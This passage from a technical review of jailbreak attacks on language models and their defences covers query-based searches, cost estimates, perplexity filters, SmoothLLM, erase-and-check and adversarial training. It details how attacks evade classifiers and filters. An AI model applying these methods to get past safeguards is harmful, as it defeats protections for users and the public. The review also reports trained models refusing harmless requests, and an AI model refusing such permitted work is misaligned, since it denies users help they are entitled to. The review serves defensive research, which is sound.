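*PAL* (2024) introduced a similar attack that can also train the surrogate on the target's replies during the search. Angell and colleagues later found that this kind of imitation improves transfer, so an attacker's queries can both test candidates and improve the surrogate.

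Around September 2023, OpenAI restricted this route when it stopped returning probabilities for text that the user supplies. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed them by combining other features of the interface, but this cost more. Scoring a 20-token prompt against a 20-token target took 400 prompt tokens and 210 reply tokens. In March 2024, OpenAI changed those features too, which left only a much more expensive method.

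Some interfaces still return token probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano can return the 20 most likely tokens. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user obtained probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* includes an error message indicating that the interface does not support token probabilities for models that reason before they reply.

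Many companies also run a classifier, a separate program that screens prompts or replies for harmful content. If the classifier returns a score, an attacker can use the score to guide a search, just as with a token probability. Hayase and colleagues attacked a free OpenAI moderation service this way, which rated text between 0 and 1 in several categories. After 2,000 requests of 32 texts each, they found a 20-token suffix that kept 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings from being flagged. About a third of the strings in the full set passed without any suffix, so the search accounts for roughly the other two thirds.

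The least informative answer is a bare accept or refuse, which carries at most one bit and usually much less. If the classifier blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the average answer carries about a hundredth of a bit, because the attacker could usually have guessed it. Even so, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, February 2026) reported that an automated search with one bit of feedback per query had beaten classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The search took 660,000 queries for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 800,000 for GPT-5, all visible to the providers, and raised many flags.

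### A proof that says nothing about cost

Feedback helps an attacker only if a working prompt exists. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that one always does. The argument adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, under which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It uses Chaitin's later version, which concerns the lengths of computer programs.

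1. A policy prohibits infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a prohibited prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some prohibited prompts must therefore be ones that no program this short outputs.
3. Suppose a guardrail could verify that fact for one of these prompts. A program could then go through every prohibited prompt and every possible proof, and output the first prompt for which the guardrail accepts a proof.
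4. That program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. If n is a million, writing it down takes only 20 bits. For large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program this short can output.

The contradiction means the guardrail can't verify the fact for any prompt, however large n is. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any finite set of guardrails, and gives a second theorem for models that accept only prompts of limited length.

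The conclusion is broader than the proof. The proof concerns a fact about program length that the guardrail can't verify, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing how long a program is needed to output it. A filter that refused everything would block every harmful prompt, although it would also make the model unusable. Showing that some prompt can evade a useful filter therefore requires a further argument. Vassilev argues informally that language is endlessly ambiguous and that the number of known attacks keeps growing.

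Even if every useful guardrail has a gap, the attacker still has to find it. An attacker who tries prompts at random needs 1,000 attempts on average if one prompt in 1,000 works, but will in practice never find one if only one in 10³⁰ does. The theorem is compatible with both cases, and Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a gap. In June 2026 NIST, where Vassilev works, drew on the proof to recommend that developers keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover from successful attacks, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

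### Cost as a defence

Defenders can argue that hidden weights protect a model even if a determined search would eventually succeed. Without the weights, an attacker can't search in private and has to send candidate prompts to the provider, who can limit how many queries an account makes, close accounts that keep triggering the classifier, and look for patterns across many queries. A token search is easy to spot this way because it involves sending thousands of slightly different versions of the same text.

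The one-bit attack shows why these measures matter more than the price of the queries. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary of the research, the queries cost only about $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and $210 for OpenAI's. But the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says that repeated flags would probably have led to the closure of an ordinary account. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years. If the classifier flagged half of them and the provider closed accounts after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. (These limits are only illustrations.)

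The method also requires expertise. The institute took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Both companies have since added protections against it. The institute recommends monitoring across many queries, because judging each one separately is unlikely to be enough.

These defences do little against a transfer attack that sends a single finished string. And if a search produces a prompt that works on many requests, the attacker has to search only once and can reuse or share the prompt until the provider blocks it.

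*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) measures an attacker's effort by the working time of the institute's experts. For some models, the time they needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although they eventually broke every system they tested. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Hidden weights account for at most part of that gap, because closed services often add classifiers and other safeguards that someone running an open model can leave out.

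### Putting a price on a jailbreak

In other areas of computer security, people often describe a system's strength by its work factor, the amount of computing needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea to jailbreaks. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any attacker model and of the judge, and report how many it takes to reach a 50% success rate. One run of a model takes roughly

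operations = 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, GCG needed 20 trillion operations per request and a set of ready-made templates needed 8 trillion. On the 7-billion-parameter version, GCG needed 400 trillion and the templates 23 trillion. The larger model took 20 times as much computation to break with GCG, but less than three times as much with the templates, which don't require the weights. An attacker would choose the templates, so the smaller increase is the relevant one. Each attack ran for only ten steps, far fewer than GCG usually gets, and longer runs might change the exact ratios.

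Breaking a model takes only as much effort as the easiest attack that works. A successful test therefore sets an upper limit on the effort needed. If a test fails, it shows only that the method tested is hard, because an easier one may exist.

Developers have begun to rate jailbreaks in related terms. Kumari reported in *Explained* in November 2026 that a new framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scores a jailbreak partly by how easily others can find it and how easily they can use it.

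The broadest published price comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI. In June and July 2026, the researchers tested four leading closed models. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them so that providers could not simply block known wording. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers ran 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 assembled by an experienced attacker.

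The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on all 72 requests in that area. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

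| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. In a check against 600 human labels, the automated judge missed 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2% of the other replies as jailbreaks.

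The $58 and $278 figures are spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues also made a stricter estimate, which includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable and counts near-duplicates as less than full discoveries. That estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area.

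Biology is the exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to say that $58 bought an attack that worked in every area.

The $14,200 is a statistical estimate, not a sum anyone spent. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. Timm and colleagues use this limit to estimate the minimum that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The limit still allows for up to about 300,000 working attacks among 100 million combinations.

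All four companies hide their models' weights, so hidden weights can't explain a more than 200-fold difference in price. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, such as classifiers that screen both prompts and replies. They note that an attacker who fails on one model can move to another, so the protection a well-defended model gives the public depends partly on the least-defended model with similar abilities.

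Because the test used documented techniques, it sets a minimum that a well-defended model should meet. In its announcement, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

Timm and colleagues also left out every method that searches by querying the target and adapting to its replies, because running these methods across the whole test would have been too expensive. The $14,200 figure therefore doesn't apply to query attacks. The one-bit search beat the classifiers on earlier models from the same two companies for a few hundred dollars in queries, but it took months of research and used accounts that the providers had agreed not to ban.

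## The view that unnatural strings can be filtered or scrambled

An adversarial suffix usually looks unlike anything a person would type, and it tends to stop working when a few of its characters change. A developer can therefore try to block or scramble such strings before the model processes them, without retraining the model or knowing which search method produced them.

### Measuring how unnatural a text is

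Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens x₁ to x_n,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_n | x₁ … x_{n−1})])

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of one in ten, the prompt's perplexity is 10. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a request has ten tokens with a probability of one in ten each, and an attacker adds a suffix of ten tokens with a probability of one in 10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises from 10 to 316. If the attacker lengthens the text before the suffix to 90 tokens, also with a probability of one in ten each, the perplexity is 20. A filter with a threshold of 100 would catch the first prompt and miss the second. A windowed filter would catch both, because it splits the prompt into short chunks and rejects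 it if any chunk is above the threshold. A chunk that holds only the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 in either prompt.

### The first tests, in 2023

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter against 20-token GCG suffixes they had built on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so that all of those requests passed. Without a filter, the suffixes worked on between 4% and 96% of requests across five open models. The basic filter caught every attacked prompt on four of the models and 99% on the fifth. The windowed filter, with chunks of ten tokens, caught every attacked prompt on all five.

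The filters also reject some prompts from ordinary users, who write less tidily than people who write test sets. When Jain and colleagues ran normal instructions through the filters, the basic one rejected 6% on average and the windowed one 9%. With Vicuna computing the perplexity, the rejection rates were 11% and 15%. They considered dropping one ordinary prompt in ten untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead.

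They also tried two ways of damaging a suffix. In paraphrasing, another language model (here GPT-3.5) rewrites the prompt, and the target receives only the rewritten version. Retokenisation keeps the same characters but splits them into smaller tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". The attacker's search optimises one particular sequence of tokens, so a different split may stop the suffix from working. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging smaller pieces, and the defence skipped a random 40% of these merges.

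| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 52% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | not tested | 95% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | not tested | 78% | 78% |

Paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate to roughly the rate for plain requests. This helped a lot on Vicuna but barely on Alpaca, which rarely refused anything, because removing the suffix leaves only the model's existing refusal training as a defense.

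Both methods made ordinary answers worse. Paraphrasing lowered scores on normal instructions by around 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewriting it. Retokenisation cut Vicuna's score from 54 to 48. It also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to Vicuna from 6% to 11%, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse such requests mainly when they were split into tokens in the usual way.

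### Why a filter makes the search harder

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a string that is both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues did this by changing what GCG minimises:

loss = (1 − α) × (token-forcing loss) + α × (log perplexity)

With α at 0.1, nearly every string passed the basic filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. At higher values of α, the attack worked no better than a plain request. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 raised success before filtering from 32% to 52%, but only 32% of the shorter strings passed the windowed filter.

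They attributed this to the amount of computation discrete search takes. Slight changes to an image's pixels can serve two aims at once, whereas a token search has to find whole tokens that serve both. Suppose one swap in 100 lowers the attack loss, one in 100 keeps the text fluent, and the two are independent. Then one swap in 10,000 does both, and a GCG step that tests 512 candidates has about a 5% chance of including such a swap.

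GCG already needed five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Jain and colleagues therefore argued that a defence that further increases the computation an attacker needs is useful even if a strong enough search could beat it. They warned that this argument would weaken if text search methods improved. In 2026, AI agents wrote search methods far stronger than GCG.

Paraphrasing was easier to defeat, at least for an attacker with the paraphraser's weights. Jain and colleagues found an input that made Llama 2, used as the paraphraser, return a ten-token adversarial string exactly. This is a single example, and they expected the attack to be much harder without the weights.

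### Scrambling the characters and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed a defence that alters the prompt at random several times:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the others.

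To calculate how well this should work, they assumed that a suffix fails exactly when k or more of its characters change. Suppose also that the defence picks positions evenly across the whole prompt and that every replacement differs from the original character. If the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the defence changes M, then

P(i changes fall in the suffix) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

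where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that a copy still works is the sum of this over all i below k. The prompts that Robey and colleagues built for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. With k = 5 and ten independent copies, the formula gives these results.

| Characters changed | Chance that one copy still works | Chance that the attack wins the vote |
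|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 47% | 31% |
| 12 | 7.7% | 0.003% |
| 16 | 0.7% | less than one in a billion |

In the experiments, the defence with more than six copies cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 52% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. With only two copies and 10% of the characters changed, the rate was still 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The attack has to succeed on both copies in that case, so the calculation with k = 5 would give a rate of almost zero. Some of the excess may come from the judge, which looked for refusal phrases. Robey and colleagues found that the model often responded to heavily scrambled prompts by complaining about unrelated words, and such judges classify those replies as jailbreaks.

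Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption itself and found that success has no sharp cut-off. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the share that still worked after i scattered changes was roughly

0.292 × e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013

The first term shrinks by about 31% with each change, as it would if each change had a 31% chance of altering a character the attack needs. The success rate is 5.8% after five changes and never falls below 1.3%. The vote removes these remaining successes if every scrambled copy has a 1.3% chance of working, but not if 1.3% of the prompts work however the defence scrambles them. The curve averages over prompts, so it fits either explanation.

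SmoothLLM also slows the model and makes it less accurate. Robey and colleagues point out that it needs at most about 20 runs of the model, compared with 256,000 for GCG. But the attacker runs a search only once, while the developer has to do the extra runs on every prompt from every user. On a set of questions about everyday physical situations, using 20 copies of each prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence replaced one block covering 5% of the characters, and to 64.3% when it replaced the same number at scattered positions.

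### Readable prompts under the same defences

An attacker can avoid the problem altogether by giving up token strings. Chao and colleagues sent prompts from PAIR and GCG through SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of characters changed, and through a perplexity filter. (On the GPT models, the GCG strings came from Vicuna.)

| Target | Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
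| Vicuna | PAIR | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 25% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 4% | 1% | 0% |

On Vicuna, the filter removed 8% of PAIR's successes and 95% of GCG's, while SmoothLLM removed 56% of PAIR's and 91% of GCG's. PAIR lost a much larger share of its successes on GPT-3.5, so readable prompts aren't always fluent enough to pass the filter. Still, PAIR kept a higher success rate than GCG in every defended test.

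In these tests, both attacks built their prompts on undefended models, and Chao and colleagues added the defences only afterwards. The figures therefore probably understate what either attack could do. An attacker could adapt PAIR without redesigning it, by running its loop against the defended model.

Voting across scrambled copies can even help an attack prompt that usually survives scrambling. If each copy has an 80% chance of working, the attack wins a majority vote of ten 97% of the time. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that random character changes give only moderate protection against PAIR and harm ordinary answers too much, so it proposes rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning instead.

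Prompt injection shows a similar pattern. In static tests on Gemini 2.0 reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a beam search attack succeeded 17.6% of the time against paraphrasing. TAP, which writes readable prompts, succeeded 77.4% of the time against paraphrasing and 99.8% against a perplexity filter.

An attacker can also combine readable and unnatural text, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did by adding a string found by random search to a hand-written template. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), that attack succeeded on 61% to 88% of requests, depending on the model, against four models protected by a perplexity filter, while GCG never exceeded 3%. This is probably because the long readable template lowers the average perplexity of the whole prompt, as the 90 ordinary tokens did in the earlier example.

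### Comparing attacks under an equal limit

The static tests do not show whether token searches would still be stronger than other attacks if they had to produce equally fluent text. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) set the same perplexity limit for five attacks and adapted each attack to it.

Their measure doesn't use a neural network. It estimates the probability of a token from the one before it:

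p(b after a) = (times the pair "a b" occurs) / (times a occurs)

The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, with one added to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't have a probability of zero. A prompt fails if any eight consecutive tokens have a perplexity above 38,276, and 99.9% of ordinary prompts pass. The counts and the limit are the same whichever model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pairs of tokens made a prompt fail.

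When the attacks did not account for the filter, it stopped nearly all strings from GCG and from the random search with a template. Boreiko and colleagues then changed the searches to accept only candidates within the limit. They ran every attack on 300 harmful requests to each of ten open models.

| Attack | No limit, average | Within the limit, average | Within the limit, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
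| Random search in a template | 89% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 0% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 2% |
| BEAST (a beam search for fluent suffixes) | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that token searches beat attacks designed to be readable, even when all must meet the same limit. This conclusion is convincing for the random search but less so for GCG, which AutoDAN beat on four of the ten models. The comparison may also understate how well readable prompts work. Without any limit, PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests to Vicuna-13B in this comparison and on 88% in the test by Chao and colleagues. The two tests used different requests and judges, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a standing instruction to be safe.

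Their result contradicts the tentative conclusion from 2023 that a search can't satisfy both a windowed filter and the attack objective. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the random search succeeded 90% of the time without a filter. Against a windowed filter of the kind Jain and colleagues used, it succeeded 62% of the time and needed about seven times as much computation. It also succeeded 62% of the time against the filter based on word pairs, with one and a half times as much computation.

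Part of the difference may come from how the two teams handled fluency. The 2023 weighted loss keeps rewarding a string for becoming more fluent even after it is fluent enough to pass, while a search that just rejects candidates over the limit can otherwise optimize only for the attack. The searches also differed, so the handling of fluency may not explain all of it.

On AI agents, too, these defenses fail more often when the attack is designed to get past them. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), strings built without regard to a perplexity filter succeeded 24% of the time on an agent that ran on Vicuna-7B, and strings built to evade it succeeded 76% of the time. On an agent that ran on Llama-3-8B and used paraphrasing as the defense, the success rate was 8% for strings built without regard to paraphrasing and 54% for strings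 built to withstand it.

A developer can tighten the threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues set it so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, the random search rarely exceeded a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But someone then has to deal with the rejected 5%, and rejection rates differ widely between languages. Even at the looser threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% of a set of requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish, because its counts come mainly from English text.

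### A guarantee against added tokens

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defense with a guarantee that no search can overcome. It uses a safety filter, a program that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, erase-and-check blocks the prompt.

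Suppose the filter recognises "Give me a pancake recipe" as forbidden. If an attacker adds a suffix of up to d tokens, one of the shortened versions will be exactly the original request, so the procedure will block it. The procedure therefore blocks at least as large a share of harmful requests with suffixes as the filter recognises without them. Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 plain harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, recognised 100% of 120. The guarantee matters because a version of GCG aimed at DistilBERT alone needed only 12 added tokens to get every harmful request labelled safe.

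SmoothLLM's calculation holds only if adversarial suffixes stop working after as few character changes as it assumes. Erase-and-check, which deletes tokens and checks what remains, assumes nothing about the adversarial string except its maximum length and where the attacker may put it. The number of versions it must check grows as the attacker gets more choice of position. For a 40-token prompt with at most 20 adversarial tokens, it checks up to 21 versions if those tokens must come at the end, 611 if they can form one block anywhere, and about 619 billion if they can be scattered throughout the prompt.

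| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

With DistilBERT on one GPU, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster method that checks only a random 30% of the versions with shortened endings. It caught more than 90% of GCG's suffixes in under 0.03 seconds, but it does not provide the guarantee.

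Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one safe text in 1,000, and its errors were independent, 611 checks would block 46% of safe prompts. In practice the errors are far from independent. DistilBERT, which had seen shortened safe prompts in training, still passed 98% of safe prompts when checking for blocks of up to 30 tokens. But those prompts came from ChatGPT and may not include difficult cases. The filter would always block "Give me a pancake recipe is a request you refuse. Why?" if it forbids the first five words on their own and d is large enough to erase the rest.

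The guarantee doesn't cover rewording. "What did people put in pancakes in the 1950s?" doesn't contain the forbidden request, so erasing parts of it can't recover that request. PAIR's prompts, translations and role-play fall outside the guarantee for the same reason, unless the filter recognises them.

Input defences are still worth having against ready-made suffixes. A filter based on word pairs needs only a table lookup, and it forces attackers either to search for suffixes that stay within its threshold or to write readable prompts. The filter doesn't make the model itself harder to jailbreak, so it offers no protection against prompts that pass it.

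## The view that training on cheap continuous attacks protects against discrete ones

Adversarial training changes the model itself, unlike a filter. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse even under attack. Doing this with real token strings takes an enormous amount of computation. Some researchers argue that developers can instead attack the model's embeddings or activations with a fraction of the computation, and that a model trained to withstand those attacks will also withstand token strings.

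### The cost of the inner search

Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over requests x of [ the maximum over x′ in N(x) of L(θ, x′) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, N(x) is the set of attacked versions of the request x, and L is a loss that is high when the model is likely to give a harmful reply. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the developer tries to solve the outer minimization. In practice, the developer searches for a strong attack on the current weights, adjusts the weights slightly, and searches again, because the old attack may no longer be the strongest.

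For an image classifier, N(x) contains every picture whose pixels differ slightly from the original, and a few gradient steps usually find a strong attack. For suffixes, N(x) contains the request followed by any 20 tokens, so the inner search is a discrete optimisation. GCG needs about 256,000 forward passes per request. A training run of 1,000 updates, with 64 requests per update, would need 64,000 such searches, or about 16 billion forward passes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes to find one string on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the searches would keep one GPU busy for almost two and a half years.

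### A stored pool of suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues cut this cost with a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It keeps a pool of 180 attack strings and improves them a little at a time as the model changes. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw eight strings from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, using the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights so that the harmful target text becomes less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
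4. Return the improved strings to the pool.

Five steps are a hundredth of a normal GCG run, but the weights change only slightly with each update, so a string from the pool is usually a good starting point for the next search. Every 50 updates, the method resets 20% of the pool to keep the strings varied.

Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B. Mazeika and colleagues saw smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, and suggested that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

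### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, dropped the token search altogether. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, the opening of a harmful reply, and a refusal, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Convert the request into its embeddings e and add a small change δ to each one.
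3. Use ten gradient steps to find the changes that make the harmful reply most likely, without letting any change grow longer than a limit r.
4. Keep those changes in place and adjust the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
5. Train on ordinary conversations as well, without any attack, so that the model stays useful.

The loss has three terms, called the toward, away and utility losses:

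loss = −log p(refusal | e + δ) + log p(harmful reply | e + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The away loss can fall without limit. Cutting the probability p of a harmful reply from one in a billion to one in two billion lowers the loss as much as cutting p from 1/2 to 1/4, although only the second change matters. In early trials the away loss tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs beyond which lowering the loss further brings almost no benefit. R2D2 uses −log(1 − p) instead, which levels off as p approaches zero, but in CAT that version gave a much worse balance between safety and usefulness.

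They trained five open models and tested each on 40 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

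In 2024 this was strong evidence that training against attacks on embeddings can protect against adversarial token strings, because GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model even though no GCG string had appeared in training. As a check, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-Mini on refusals with a related loss, but without attacking the embeddings. GCG's success rate changed by no more than 2.5 points, or one request out of 40.

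PAIR's readable prompts, however, worked as often as before on Phi-3-Mini and nearly as often on Mistral. They worked much less often on Zephyr, but that improvement is uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to the CAT version of Zephyr and 60% to the R2D2 version. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tested released versions of both and found the reverse, 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. Each team used 40 requests from the same collection, so the difference probably comes mostly from how they ran PAIR. With a difference this large, neither result settles which training method protects better against readable prompts.

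### How much cheaper, and at what price

Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, a ratio of about 708. The paper's headline figure of 299 times less computing is for CAPO, a variant that trains without ordinary conversations but took 553,000 passes. The R2D2 count assumes 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would lower the ratio for CAT to about 177.

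The difference between R2D2 and CAT is closer to tenfold in GPU time than to the several hundredfold suggested by counting passes. Dékány and colleagues put R2D2 at 128 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and CAT at about 13. Counting passes exaggerates the difference because a GPU can test many GCG candidates at once, while the gradient steps of a continuous attack have to run one after another.

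Adversarial training can make a model much less useful, and common tests miss this. Knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, usually omit the markers that indicate a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of them and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their style.

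In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained six models with CAT and measured how useful they were in open conversation. The last column shows how often another language model rated each trained model's answers above those of an old OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 21% | 46% → 15% | 91% → 77% |
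| Llama-2-7B | 41% → 24% | 24% → 13% | 87% → 68% |
| Gemma-2B | 42% → 18% | 21% → 4% | 64% → 42% |
| Vicuna-7B | 85% → 13% | 64% → 8% | 77% → 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% → 3% | 42% → 5% | 86% → 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% → 7% | 56% → 12% | 91% → 16% |

PAIR did much worse here than in the 2024 test, but the three models on which GCG was weakest also lost the most usefulness. Some of their apparent safety may come from answering everything badly. Fu and Wang propose an extra penalty on the embedding table, which nearly doubled the share of preferred answers for Vicuna and Mistral and slightly reduced their robustness. For Llama-3.1, the penalty lowered the share of preferred answers further, to 30%.

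### Why embeddings might cover tokens

The strongest theoretical reason to expect protection is containment. Every token has an embedding, so every token is a point in embedding space. Let T be the set of these points and R a region that contains all of them. For a prompt of n tokens,

maximum loss over all token strings in Tⁿ ≤ maximum loss over all points in Rⁿ

because every string counted on the left is also counted on the right. If a developer proved that the right-hand side was too low for a harmful reply, no prompt of n tokens could be a jailbreak, whether GCG or a person wrote it.

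The tokens in the earlier toy vocabulary lie at 0, 0.9 and 3. A model that is safe at every point from 0 to 3 is safe on all three tokens, but one that is safe only within 0.5 of the token at 0 might be unsafe on the other two.

CAT trains on regions of the smaller kind. Its limit r is between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a region of this size contains other tokens' embeddings only where embeddings cluster tightly. The changes also apply only to positions the request already occupies. Appending a 20-token suffix adds 20 positions, so the result is outside the region for any r.

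CAT also proves nothing about the region it does cover, because ten gradient steps can fail to find an attack that exists. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on r, their embedding attack drove the loss to zero on every trained model. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore high for these models, so containment can't be the reason they resist GCG.

Perhaps the training makes refusal harder to disturb in general, so both kinds of attack need more effort. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model's loss under a continuous attack closely tracked its loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. However, their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a comparison of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

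Fu and Wang offer a proof for a much simpler system, a transformer with linear attention that solves linear regression problems from examples in its input. They show that the system's error under attack is at most about

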